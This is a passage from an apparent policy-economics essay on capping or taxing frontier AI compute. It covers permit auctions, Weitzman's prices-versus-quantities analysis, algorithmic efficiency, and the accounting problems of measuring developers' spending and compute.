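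A compute cap can have similar effects, especially if the regulator hands out permits according to past use. In the benchmark contest, three developers competing for a $120 billion prize spend a total of $80 billion without a cap and keep $40 billion. If the regulator limits total spending to $50 billion and gives them all the permits for free, they keep $70 billion. They would have reason to support such a cap even if they saw no danger in AI.

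A newcomer would have to buy permits from the companies it wants to challenge, and they might prefer to hoard them. A rule that companies must use a minimum share of their compute to serve customers could be just as hard on a newcomer. A company training its first model has nothing to sell, so it cannot use 70 percent of its compute to serve customers, and if the rule applies before it has a product, it can't do the research it needs to develop one. Companies that already have customers keep their relative positions, because one with ten times as much compute is allowed to do ten times as much research.

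Incumbents would also profit from higher prices if the cap covered all compute. Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which fierce competition leaves each leading company with a 1 percent profit on $10 trillion of annual revenue. Suppose a cap then cut the quantity each company sold by 5 percent. If demand had an elasticity of one and costs were proportional to quantity, revenue would stay the same and costs would fall by 5 percent. Each company's annual profit would rise from $100 billion to about $600 billion.

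### Replies to the charge

In response to a related complaint, Kahn (2026) argues in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (DMVs are the American offices that issue driving licenses) that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. But an industry can thrive because regulation keeps competitors out, so this argument does not settle the matter.

Auctioning the permits is a better answer. In the contest with three developers, each permit is worth 1.4, so an auction of all 50 could raise 70. The developers would then spend the whole prize on research and permits and make no profit, compared with 40 without a cap. The regulator could leave them as well off as before by giving away 57 percent of the permits and auctioning the rest. With only three bidders, the auction might well raise less than 70. Still, a company's willingness to accept an auction would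 be better evidence of its motives than its public support for a slowdown.

A regulator can also reserve some permits for newcomers. Suppose it sets aside 5 of the 50 and divides them among all who enter. Together these permits are worth 7, so if entry costs 2, no more than three newcomers come in. Total spending stays at 50, and newcomers spend at most 6 on entry. In the benchmark, by contrast, giving every developer a free equal share attracted 35 developers. If entry costs 10, the reserve has to be at least a seventh of all permits to attract anyone. The regulator would have to forbid newcomers to resell their permits, or people would set up companies just to get permits and sell them to the leaders.

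A cap that applied only at the frontier might even hurt the leaders, because followers wouldn't need permits until they reached it. If followers are six months behind, a leader that stopped advancing would lose its advantage, and much of its pricing power, in about that time.

The article *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues against passing new laws for new technologies because they entrench incumbents and suppress experiments, and argues that the general rules of the common law work better. But courts usually apply those rules after someone has been harmed, which would be too late in a catastrophe.

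Goldstein and Salib question whether some protection for incumbents would be bad. They draw on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, which found that companies innovate most when they face enough competition to spur them but can still profit from their inventions. On this view, today's concentration in AI "might be near-optimal", because the leaders earn high profits for a few months before followers compete those profits away.

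Goldstein and Salib also oppose regulating AI companies like utilities. They argue that many companies should make large bets because nobody can predict which line of research will succeed. A cap with permits would let companies choose their own bets but would reduce the number or size of those bets.

Their argument is about innovation, but a cap is meant to prevent faster innovation at the frontier. Higher profits for the winner also give every developer more reason to race, evade the cap or lobby against it. There is a separate safety argument for having a few well-funded developers, since Dziuda expects them to be able to afford both speed and safety. Both arguments support tolerating some of the profits that leading developers already earn, but not adding to them by giving permits away.

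## Setting the level of a cap, and the choice between a cap and a tax

An auction of permits would return to the public some of the profits that a cap creates for developers, and so would a tax on compute. A cap fixes the amount of compute and lets its price vary, while a tax fixes the price and lets developers choose the amount. A regulator with full information could reach the same outcome with either. But real regulators have to set the cap or tax before they know how much developers would lose by using less compute, and their mistakes have different effects under the two policies.

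### Caps and taxes when costs are uncertain

Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), asked which of the two comes closer to the best outcome. He calls this a second-best problem, because the ideal instruction would tell firms what to do in every possible situation, and no regulator can write one. Applied to compute, his formula for the advantage of a tax over a cap is

Δ = σ²(k − m)/(2k²).

σ² is the variance of the regulator's error in estimating what another unit of compute is worth to developers. This value falls by k with each unit they use, so k is also the rate at which the marginal cost of restraint rises. The harm from another unit rises by m with each unit used. When m is greater than k, Δ is negative and the cap is better.

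Suppose developers already using q units value the next one at 12 − q on average, but the starting value is equally likely to be 10 or 14. The variance of the starting value is then 4, and k is 1. If the next unit does 3q of harm, the best amount on average is 3 units, and the regulator can aim for it with a cap of 3 or a tax of 9 per unit. Under the tax, developers use 1 unit if the starting value is 10 and 5 units if it is 14.

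| Harm from the next unit | Best amount | Amount under the cap | Amount under the tax | Expected loss, cap | Expected loss, tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3q (steep) | 2.5 or 3.5 | 3 | 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Always 9 (flat) | 1 or 5 | 3 | 1 or 5 | 2 | 0 |

With steep harm the cap is better by 4, and with flat harm the tax is better by 2, which matches the formula. Weitzman had the impression that prices are a disastrous choice far more often than quantities. For example, if a rescue operation needs a certain number of flights, offering airlines a price per flight could bring too few.

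Marginal harm from frontier AI may well rise steeply, for instance if systems become dangerous only above some level of capability. But the regulator has to act on expected harm, and not knowing where the danger starts makes expected marginal harm flatter. Suppose a catastrophe that does 108 of harm happens once compute passes a threshold, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 12 units. Each unit then adds a one-in-twelve chance of catastrophe, or 9 of expected harm, and the tax is better. A regulator that knew the threshold was just above 3 units would want a cap of 3.

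The formula also assumes that surprises about value are unrelated to surprises about harm. In AI they are probably related, since a breakthrough that makes compute more useful for research is likely to make it more dangerous too. Suppose that each unit does 7 of harm when the starting value is 10, and 11 when it is 14. The best amount is now 3 units in both cases, so the cap is exactly right, while the tax of 9 lets developers use 5 units when compute is most dangerous. Weitzman shows that this kind of correlation always strengthens the case for a quantity limit. I think this is the best argument for capping frontier compute instead of taxing it, because it holds even if nobody knows how steeply the harm rises.

 

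### What few developers change

Weitzman also compared a tax with separate quotas for several producers. The tax has an advantage in this case because compute goes to whichever developers turn out to value it most. The table extends the steep-harm example to several equal developers, keeping their combined demand the same on average however many there are. The value each developer places on its next unit of compute may be 2 higher or lower than expected. Positive figures mean the tax does better.

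| Developers | Tax against fixed quotas, unrelated surprises | Tax against fixed quotas, correlation of 0.5 | Tax against tradable permits, unrelated surprises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| 2 | −1 | −2.5 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | −1.3 |
| 10 | 1.4 | −1.3 | −0.4 |
| Very many | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Unrelated surprises cancel out only when there are many developers, as with the regulator's errors in the benchmark, and total compute under a tax then becomes predictable. *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control under Asymmetric Information* (Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington, 2010) makes a similar point about polluting firms. Frontier developers also use similar chips and methods, so they probably share many surprises, and shared surprises don't cancel out however many developers there are.

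If no trader can influence the price, tradable permits allocate compute to the developers that value it most, as a tax does. The remaining difference is that a tax leaves total compute uncertain, and this uncertainty matters most when there are few developers.

A further reason to prefer a cap is that, in a contest, the tax rate needed to hold spending at a given level depends on the size of the prize and the number of developers. In the benchmark contest for a prize of 120 billion dollars, three developers spend 80 billion, and a 60 percent tax on their spending would reduce this to 50 billion. If the prize turned out to be 240 billion, they would spend 100 billion despite the tax, while a cap would keep spending at 50 billion. The extra spending would be wasteful if the larger prize consisted only of profits taken from rivals. With the original prize, the tax rate needed to reduce spending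 to 50 billion is 20 percent for two developers and 116 percent for ten.

Each developer knows its own costs better than the regulator does and can gain by misreporting them. In the steep-harm example, the best cap is a quarter of the average starting value, so a developer that wants a looser cap exaggerates what compute is worth. Under a tax, it would understate that value to get a lower rate. If developers convinced the regulator that the average starting value was 8 instead of 12, the regulator would expect them to use little compute and would set a tax of 6 instead of 9. They would then use 6 units instead of 3.

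Each developer's report has more effect on the cap when there are few developers. If the regulator averages the reports and one developer overstates its value by 4, the cap rises by 11 percent with three developers but by 0.3 percent with a hundred. A racing developer might instead understate its value to get a tighter cap, because a limit on everyone's spending can raise profits.

The regulator could set a tax and correct it after seeing how developers respond, but Kennedy and colleagues warn that developers can game this too. A developer that expects high use to bring a higher tax may limit its use until the regulator has set the final rate.

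Countries that choose separately may also prefer taxes where a global regulator would choose a cap. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, finds that a country acting strategically should apply the original rule to its own costs and benefits, if uncertainties are independent across countries. If two equal countries shared the developers and the harm in the steep-harm example, each country's own marginal harm would rise by only 1.5 per unit, while its marginal cost of restraint would rise by 2, so each would choose a tax.

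### A cap with a fee for exceeding it

A regulator can combine a cap with a tax. *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) combines tradable permits with charges. In the steep-harm example, the regulator could issue 3 permits and charge a fee of 10.5 for each unit beyond them. If the starting value is 14, developers pay for an extra half unit and use 3.5, which is the best amount. If it is 10, they use 3, which is more than the best amount of 2.5. Paying them 7.5 for each unused permit would bring them down to 2.5.

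The example works perfectly because only two starting values are possible. With more than two, the permits, fee and payment follow the rising harm only roughly.

When there are few developers, the fee also limits market power. In the earlier example, the leader held all 8 permits and sold only 1.33 of them, at a price of 4.67. If the small developers could pay a fee of 4.2 per unit instead, the leader could not charge more than that and would sell 1.8 permits. It would also have less to gain from hoarding, since its rivals could always pay the fee. The payment for unused permits has the opposite effect because it rewards a developer for keeping permits from others.

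Like a luxury tax, the fee makes the total less certain. If one oversized training run could cause a catastrophe, the regulator would want the fee to be so high that nobody paid it.

Some more complicated schemes become practical when there are few developers. In *Optimal Rewards for Economic Regulation*, Weitzman proposed combining a price with a penalty for missing a quantity target. Kennedy and colleagues explain that each firm would need its own target, and they think regulators rarely use such schemes because the schemes are too complex. Individual targets are hard to set for thousands of polluters, but with four AI developers the main difficulty would be the lobbying that each target would attract.

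With a single developer, the regulator could charge a price that rises with use in line with marginal harm, and the developer would then choose the best amount whatever its costs were. Kennedy and colleagues point out that with two or more developers, larger firms would pay more for their last unit than smaller firms under the same schedule, so the reduction would cost more than necessary.

### Proposals to tax AI

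Most current proposals for taxing AI have other aims. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives three reasons for such taxes: to discourage harmful activity, to redistribute gains and costs, and to pay for oversight. Senator Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would make large AI companies pay a one-time tax in stock. Virginia has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use.

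How companies respond to a tax depends on what is taxed. A tax on electricity use encourages efficiency, while a tax on reserved capacity encourages steadier use. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, favor a tax on tokens, the units of text that models process, over a tax on computing operations, because they think it would interfere less with innovation. Their token tax would apply only to final customers. A regulator trying to slow frontier research would prefer the tax on computing operations, because a token tax makes serving customers less profitable and leaves research untaxed.

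Taxes have a political advantage over caps in the United States. Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass major tax legislation by a simple majority, whereas other AI bills usually need 60 votes in the Senate. A plain cap raises no money, so it probably could not pass by a simple majority. The president could veto either a tax or a cap.

The economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, should fund safety research. In the contest with three developers, the 60 percent tax would raise 30 billion dollars while reducing the race. But the revenue depends on the race continuing, so a tax high enough to stop most frontier research would raise little.

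João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, also economists, argue that taxes are inadequate when developers' beliefs about risk differ. Suppose that a unit of research causes 9 units of expected harm, of which 3 fall on the developer itself. A developer that agrees with this estimate already takes the 3 into account and needs a tax of 6, while one that thinks AI is harmless needs a tax of 9. At any uniform rate, the less worried developer does too much research relative to the other. Tradable permits have the same flaw, since they tend to end up with whoever worries least. Fixed limits for each developer avoid it. With only a few developers, the difference between two executives' beliefs could matter a great deal.

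### How better algorithms loosen a cap

A fixed cap set at the right level becomes too loose over time, because better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same chips, which increases their "effective compute" every year. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 3 a year. Their 95 percent interval for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months, or a yearly factor of 1.8 to 5.3. The estimate uses language models released up to 2023, so it predates today's reasoning models and AI systems that do much of the research themselves. A yearly factor of 6 is therefore worth planning for.

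| Yearly efficiency gain | Effective compute after one year | After two years | After three years | Monthly cut needed to hold it constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 4.8% |
| 3 times | 3 | 9 | 27 | 8.7% |
| 6 times | 6 | 36 | 216 | 13.9% |

A fixed cap would still slow developers considerably. At the middle rate, effective compute would grow 9-fold in two years under the cap, compared with 144-fold without it if developers' compute doubled every six months.

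The regulator could write a shrinking cap into law, but uncertainty about how fast efficiency will improve makes this risky. If the cap shrinks by a factor of 3 each year and efficiency improves by a factor of 6, effective compute still quadruples in two years. If those rates are reversed, effective compute falls to a quarter. Adjusting the cap to measured progress would avoid both errors, but developers would then have a reason to hide their best methods. With three developers, one company's secret could account for much of the industry's progress.

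### Whether a cap slows algorithmic progress

Developers need compute to test new algorithms, so a cap might also slow the algorithmic improvements that undermine it. Barnett examined this by cataloging 36 innovations used to train two openly available models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he used the original paper to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware. The experiments behind the transformer, the design modern language models are based on, ran on a single machine with eight chips.

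Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under various caps. About half would have been possible with no more computing operations than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. About half would also have been possible with no more hardware than eight Nvidia H100 chips. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

A limit on operations and a limit on hardware would stop different innovations. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations, in many cases because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and could be checked without a full training run. But some of the nine needed many chips at once. Researchers tested ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, on hardware about 600 times as fast as the hardware used for the transformer.

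Barnett's estimates leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the innovations took more compute than he estimated. His catalog also excludes the leading companies' secret methods and everything developers do to improve a model after its initial training. But researchers with less compute would probably run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner. The catalog counts innovations without measuring how much each one helped, so the half that a strict cap would have blocked could account for much more or much less than half of the progress.

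Caps might slow progress more in the future. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the number of operations needed grew about 2.5-fold each year. If this continues to 2028, the typical innovation will need around 1,000 H100 chips. Barnett suggests that a cap at that level could slow progress, but it would be a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

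A cap that covers only the frontier developers would also miss research done elsewhere. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett cataloged for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek had developed only five, and even that count could be too high because he suspects that developers cite their own work too often. Frontier developers can therefore benefit from a much larger research community that the cap does not restrict, at least as long as that community keeps publishing.

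### Spending on talent and data instead

A developer that is not allowed to buy more chips can hire more researchers, buy better data or pay for more efficient software. How much this weakens a compute cap depends on how well these inputs can replace compute. Suppose a developer's progress equals the square root of the product of its spending on compute and its spending on researchers. With a budget of 100, it spends 50 on each and makes 50 units of progress. If a cap limits its compute spending to 25 and it spends the other 75 on researchers, its progress falls only to 43. Halving its total budget would reduce its progress to 25. To get the same reduction with a compute cap alone, the regulator would have to cut compute spending from 50 to about 7.

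The result changes if each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute for experiments. Halving compute then halves progress, and the extra researchers add nothing. Frontier research probably lies between the two cases, since new ideas still need testing.

A spending cap limits these substitutions because it covers salaries and data as well as chips. It also limits a switch to better, more expensive chips, which a compute cap would not do if it counted chips instead of operations. But a fixed spending cap allows more compute as prices fall. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing performance available per dollar grows about 1.3-fold each year. If algorithms also improved threefold each year, a fixed budget would buy 15 times as much effective compute after two years, compared with 9 times under a fixed compute cap. A limit on new spending also would not cover free algorithms or chips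 that a developer already owns.

Some of the money that moves into talent may do little harm. If a few developers compete for the same small group of experts, higher salaries mostly raise the experts' income rather than the amount of research. A spending cap that included salaries would then limit pay more than it reduced danger, and the developers would benefit from paying lower wages, which they could not legally agree among themselves to do.

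A regulator worried about substitution could cap both compute and spending. The compute cap would limit the largest training runs as chips became cheaper, and the spending cap would keep developers from moving all of the savings into other inputs.

### What a regulator can promise in advance

The right level also depends on how much protection safety researchers can produce in the extra time a cap gives them, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks what a regulator can guarantee without knowing that amount. The regulator in the paper promises that, for a laboratory in the takeoff period, the monthly hazard of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling and no capability will arrive more than 12 months late. The limit is 12 months because a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

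In Gan's scenario, the ceiling is 0.049 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling. Safety knowledge reduces the logarithm of the hazard, by at most 0.236 a month when the laboratory uses all of its compute for safety. It therefore needs at least

ln(57)/0.236 ≈ 17 months

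to make the final model safe enough. The two promises together allow 30 months, which is the 18 months that development takes at full speed plus the 12 months of delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months of nothing else would be too little, and no rule can keep both promises.

Gan also describes a strategy that works if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed value. The laboratory spends a year on safety research alone, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. Because its compute has quadrupled during the year, capability research takes 12.5 percent of it instead of 50 percent, and the rest can go to safety. At the minimum productivity, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent. Customers get nothing for 30 months, so they lose 13 percent of the value they would have received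 over five years.

Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would make the promises less burdensome. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as Gan assumes, the laboratory could begin with only 7.5 months of it, and customers would lose 4.1 percent. If productivity might lie between 57 and 69 percent, Gan's results don't show whether any strategy works.

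The strategy depends on total compute continuing to grow, because that growth lets the laboratory do safety and capability research at the same time. A cap that froze total compute would leave much less for safety, but a cap on research compute would not.

Limits on the research share fix when capabilities arrive but leave the risk uncertain, whereas a ceiling fixes the risk but leaves the delay uncertain. Gan compares this with Weitzman's choice between prices and quantities. If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, one version of the ceiling delays development by 25 months, and if it is a quarter as productive, by 52 months. A government that fears a foreign rival would probably abandon the ceiling long before then.

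As in Gan's racing model, slowing down can raise the risk if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, a research share of 7.7 percent increases the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers it by 4.7 points, because the laboratory resumes with more chips and passes through the dangerous stages faster. The benefit of the pause assumes that rapid progress is no more dangerous per step than slow progress, which many people who worry about a sudden takeoff would dispute.

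A monthly ceiling on the hazard can also leave the total risk high. If the hazard stayed at 0.049 for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent. The total risk under Gan's strategy is much lower only because the hazard is far below the ceiling most of the time. A regulator that cares about the total risk could set a budget for the whole period instead.

Gan's laboratory always obeys and has no competitors inside the country. With several developers, the regulator would have to divide the ceiling among them, and a fourth company would reduce each developer's share from 1.6 to 1.2 percent a month. The existing developers would then have to slow down or persuade the regulator to keep the newcomer out. Developers would also supply much of the evidence about how effective safety research is, and each would get a looser rule if the regulator overestimated that effectiveness.

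## Measuring spending and compute

To enforce a cap, a regulator has to measure either spending or compute. Companies already keep audited accounts of their spending, but accounting rules exist mainly to inform investors. Under those rules, the same chip can appear as an asset, a rent payment, a discount or nothing at all, depending on who owns it and how the developer pays for it.

### What counts as frontier spending

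Most of the money pays for compute. Epoch AI divided up the expenses of three developers for which it could find figures. (Z.ai is the current name of Zhipu AI.)

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Compute for research and development | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
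| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |

MiniMax and Z.ai published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. Epoch AI relied on press reports for Anthropic, but its figures have proved fairly accurate. They imply that serving customers accounted for 40 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, and Gan puts the share at 38 percent or less, based on the company's registration statement. A cap that applied only to compute spending would have covered 57 to 70 percent of these companies' expenses.

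Even for compute alone, "spending" can mean several things, including current expenses and commitments to pay later. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it reported expenses of $8.95 billion for compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to Tom’s Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that by 10 November the company had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. A cap on new commitments would restrain a developer years before its chips arrive, while a cap on expenses would not affect these contracts until the suppliers deliver.

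The total of the commitments also depends on the definition. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) reports about $320 billion of obligations in a version of the filing dated 2 November, but also an aggregate of $895.4 billion. According to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), the aggregate includes contracts that Anthropic signed after 30 September. The aggregate excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that the company may have to pay under arrangements without a fixed amount. A regulator could therefore defend a total of $320 billion, $895 billion or more than $1,045 billion for the same company.

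Recorded expenses probably come closest to actual use, because Anthropic records the cost of compute as suppliers make it available. But a regulator would have to list the expenses that count, because a company's total losses or expenses can include items that don't pay for chips or researchers. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, of which about $94.3 billion was an accounting charge caused by a rise in the company's own valuation.

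### How developers could move spending out of the count

| Item | Who records it | How a developer could move it out |
|---|---|---|
| Owned chips | The developer, which spreads the cost over several years, and the seller | Assume a longer life for the chips, or let another company own them |
| Leases and cloud contracts | The developer and its supplier | Let an affiliate sign the contract, or postpone payments |
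| Cloud credits and discounts from investors | The investor, and the developer if the credit has a stated value | Take cheap compute in exchange for shares |
| In-house chips | The company that designs and uses them | Charge its AI division a low internal price |
| Salaries and share awards | The developer's payroll and accounts, and tax authorities | Pay in shares that are likely to rise, or place researchers in a separate organization |
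| Data | The developer and its data suppliers | Swap data for services, or copy a rival's outputs |
| Power | Utilities and data center owners | Let the landlord pay and include it in the rent |
| Acquisitions | The buyer, mostly as assets instead of research costs | Let a start-up do the research, then buy it |

Suppose a developer buys chips for $10 billion and expects them to last five years. It records an expense of $2 billion a year. If it decides that the chips will last six years, the annual expense falls to $1.67 billion, although it has the same chips. A regulator could prevent this by setting one lifetime for all developers.

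Leases offer more accounting choices. When a lease resembles a purchase, the accounts record part of each payment as interest, which a count of research spending would miss. Anthropic has five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom for TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, at a rent of about $161.2 billion before interest. In an early confidential draft, Anthropic's table of obligations had separate rows for real estate leases and infrastructure equipment leases. The public version instead divides them into operating leases and finance leases. Investors need that distinction, but a regulator can't use it to tell which leases are for machines and which are for buildings.

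**Compute from investors.** Many of the companies that sell compute to frontier developers also own part of them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes how Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and, like Microsoft, sell it computing power, compete with it and resell Claude. Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the partners due to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside the public offering. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of one non-voting class of shares as "primarily strategic business partners". OpenAI depends even more on one partner, Microsoft. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, puts OpenAI's 2025 costs at $34 billion, with close to half going to Microsoft, but these figures come from press reports, not a public filing.

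These ties make it easy to hide part of the price of compute. A supplier could charge a developer $6 billion for compute worth $10 billion, and in return buy the developer's shares for $4 billion less than they are worth. The developer has then paid $10 billion in total, but its compute bill shows only $6 billion. To correct this, the regulator would have to value the compute at its market price, and there may not be a single market price. Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts in the third quarter of 2026, and Rijo reports that Anthropic says such compute costs "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts.

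Sometimes the supplier is another frontier developer. SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, has agreed to provide Anthropic with Nvidia chips for up to $120.5 billion. These chips would count against SpaceXAI's cap if the regulator counted by owner, and against Anthropic's if it counted by spending. A regulator that mixed the two methods could count them twice or not at all. The sensible rule is to count compute against the cap of the company that decides what runs on it.

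**In-house chips.** Google trains its own models on its TPUs. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and outsiders pay $30,000 for it. With $3 billion, Google could get 300,000 chips while a rival could buy 100,000. A spending cap that counted in-house chips at cost would favor developers that design their own. The regulator could instead count Google's chips at the outside price, but the evidence for that price would come from contracts with customers such as Anthropic, in which Google also holds shares.

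**People.** American accounting rules generally value a share award on the day the company grants it. If a researcher's award is worth 10 million dollars that day and 30 million when the researcher receives the shares, the accounts still show 10 million. A fast-growing developer can therefore pay researchers more than its accounts show, an advantage that a slower-growing rival lacks. Developers could also fund researchers at a university or a friendly nonprofit and use the results. To count this work, a regulator would have to decide which outside research a developer controls.

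Some of the most valuable inputs cost the developer very little. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) mentions this alleged extraction as a possible reason why MiniMax needs fewer experiments. If the accusation is true, MiniMax benefited from Anthropic's research spending, and MiniMax's own spending records would not show how much.

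Power is easier to track because utilities meter it independently. A developer that rents its chips usually pays for electricity as part of the rent, so the regulator would have to avoid counting it twice. Electricity is probably more useful as a check on other figures than as an item of spending. If a data center draws enough power for twice as many chips as its owner has declared, inspectors have reason to investigate it. On-site generators would weaken this check unless the regulator metered them too. Observer mentions a reported $3.4 billion agreement for gas-fired generators for Anthropic, though Reuters could not independently verify it.

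Acquisitions let a developer move research outside the cap and bring it back later. A start-up might spend 2 billion dollars on research while it is too small for the cap to cover it. A frontier developer could then buy it with newly issued shares and pay no cash. The regulator could add the start-up's past research spending to the buyer's count in the year of the purchase. That would discourage such deals but also make it harder to sell start-ups that had no part in evading the cap.

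### Prices in different countries and years

Enforcing a global spending cap requires comparing budgets in different currencies. Denain and Wu converted Z.ai's accounts at 7.2 yuan to the dollar, the average rate in 2025. At that rate, a budget of 1.44 billion yuan is worth $200 million. If the yuan rose to 6.5 to the dollar, the same budget would be worth about $222 million and might exceed a cap set in dollars, even if the developer had bought no more chips.

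Wages differ between countries by more than exchange rates move. Suppose an American developer spends 70 on chips and 30 on staff, and a foreign rival pays the same for chips but a third as much for equally good staff. The rival can match the American developer for 80, so under an equal cap of 100 it can buy 25 percent more chips and staff. Economists often correct for such differences with price indexes based on what households buy, but these are a poor guide to the price of chips, which sell across borders and may cost Chinese companies more because of export controls. The regulator would need a separate correction for each type of spending, and each country would argue for the correction that favored its own developers.

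Chip prices also change over time. At the rate of improvement Barnett cites, a fixed budget buys about 2.2 times as much computing after three years. Prices can rise in the short run, as they did for Anthropic when it ran short of capacity and had to rent at short notice. Such a rise makes a spending cap stricter than the regulator intended. If the regulator relaxed the cap whenever chip prices rose, suppliers could raise prices further without losing sales.

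### Counting operations or chips

A limit on computing itself avoids exchange rates, wages and internal prices. It also measures something different from money. Denain and Wu convert the computing operations in a training run into dollars with the formula

cost = operations/(peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

A chip's peak speed is the most operations it could perform each second, and utilization is the fraction of that speed it actually achieves. For a common Nvidia chip with a peak of about 10^15 operations a second, one estimate gives plausible ranges of 15 to 35 percent for utilization and $1.50 to $3 an hour for price. A training run of 10^25 operations then costs between $12 million and $56 million. Under a spending cap, a developer with the highest utilization and lowest price in these ranges can do nearly five times as much training as one with the lowest utilization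 and highest price, while a cap on operations allows both the same amount.

The range is even less certain for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 percent utilization in their main text but 1 to 10 percent in their appendix.

**Final training runs.** Existing legal thresholds on the number of computing operations usually apply to training a particular model. But developers also run experiments, generate training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate what share of spending on research and development compute goes to the final training runs of released models.

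| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

A cap on the size of these final runs would leave between 77 and 90 percent of the spending unrestricted. MiniMax's share is the least reliable of the three, because about 40 percent of its training cost comes from a single video model that may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Z.ai's total leaves out hardware the company owns, so its true share may be lower than 12.3 percent. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because experiments involve more waiting and failed jobs.

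**What training includes.** A regulator that wanted to count all training operations would still have to define them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists some of the problems. One model may generate the data that another learns from. Training runs fail partway and restart from an earlier point, so the developer repeats some operations. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, all of its use could count as training. And if a large model discovers a better design for a small one, the small model's training is a poor measure of the research behind it. The regulator could write precise rules for each case, but it would have to revise them as methods changed. Countries might well adopt different rules, which would let developers choose the most convenient definition.

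**Registries and cloud records.** Counting chips requires fewer definitions. A registry could record the maker, owner and location of every advanced chip, and it would be easier to keep complete because few companies make them. But a registry that counted only peak speed would treat some chips as equal when they are not equally useful. The H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, has the same peak speed as the H100 but worse memory and slower connections to other chips.

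A registry also doesn't show what a chip is doing. Gan cites work by Heim and colleagues, who found that cloud providers can see whether a customer's workload is training or inference. Gan also cites Shavit, who argues that monitoring chips could verify compliance with rules on large training runs. A developer that runs its own data centers has no outside provider, so inspectors would need direct access to its systems.

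Even a perfect distinction between training and inference would not separate research from serving customers. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, because the model has to attempt many tasks before it can learn from them. Generating training data also consists largely of inference. When AI systems do research, a large part of capability research is inference too, and it could look the same in a cloud provider's records as answering customers' questions.

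Outsiders can tell little from Anthropic's accounts about how it uses its compute. According to Gan, the company describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" shared among research, model development, customers and internal use. Tom's Hardware attributes $2.38 billion of the $8.95 billion bill for the first half of 2026 to paying customers and estimates that free users took at most $640 million. That would leave at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. Internal use could range from an accountant asking Claude about a spreadsheet to a thousand copies of Claude writing code for its successor, and Anthropic does not disclose how it divides the compute.

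Suppose a developer uses 50 of its 100 units of compute for capability research, 5 for safety research and 45 for customers, and a new rule limits capability research to 25 units. If the developer relabels 10 units as safety research and 15 as internal use, it complies on paper without changing its research. Auditors who can read the code and research plans might catch the most obvious cases, but they would have more trouble with research that serves both capability and safety.

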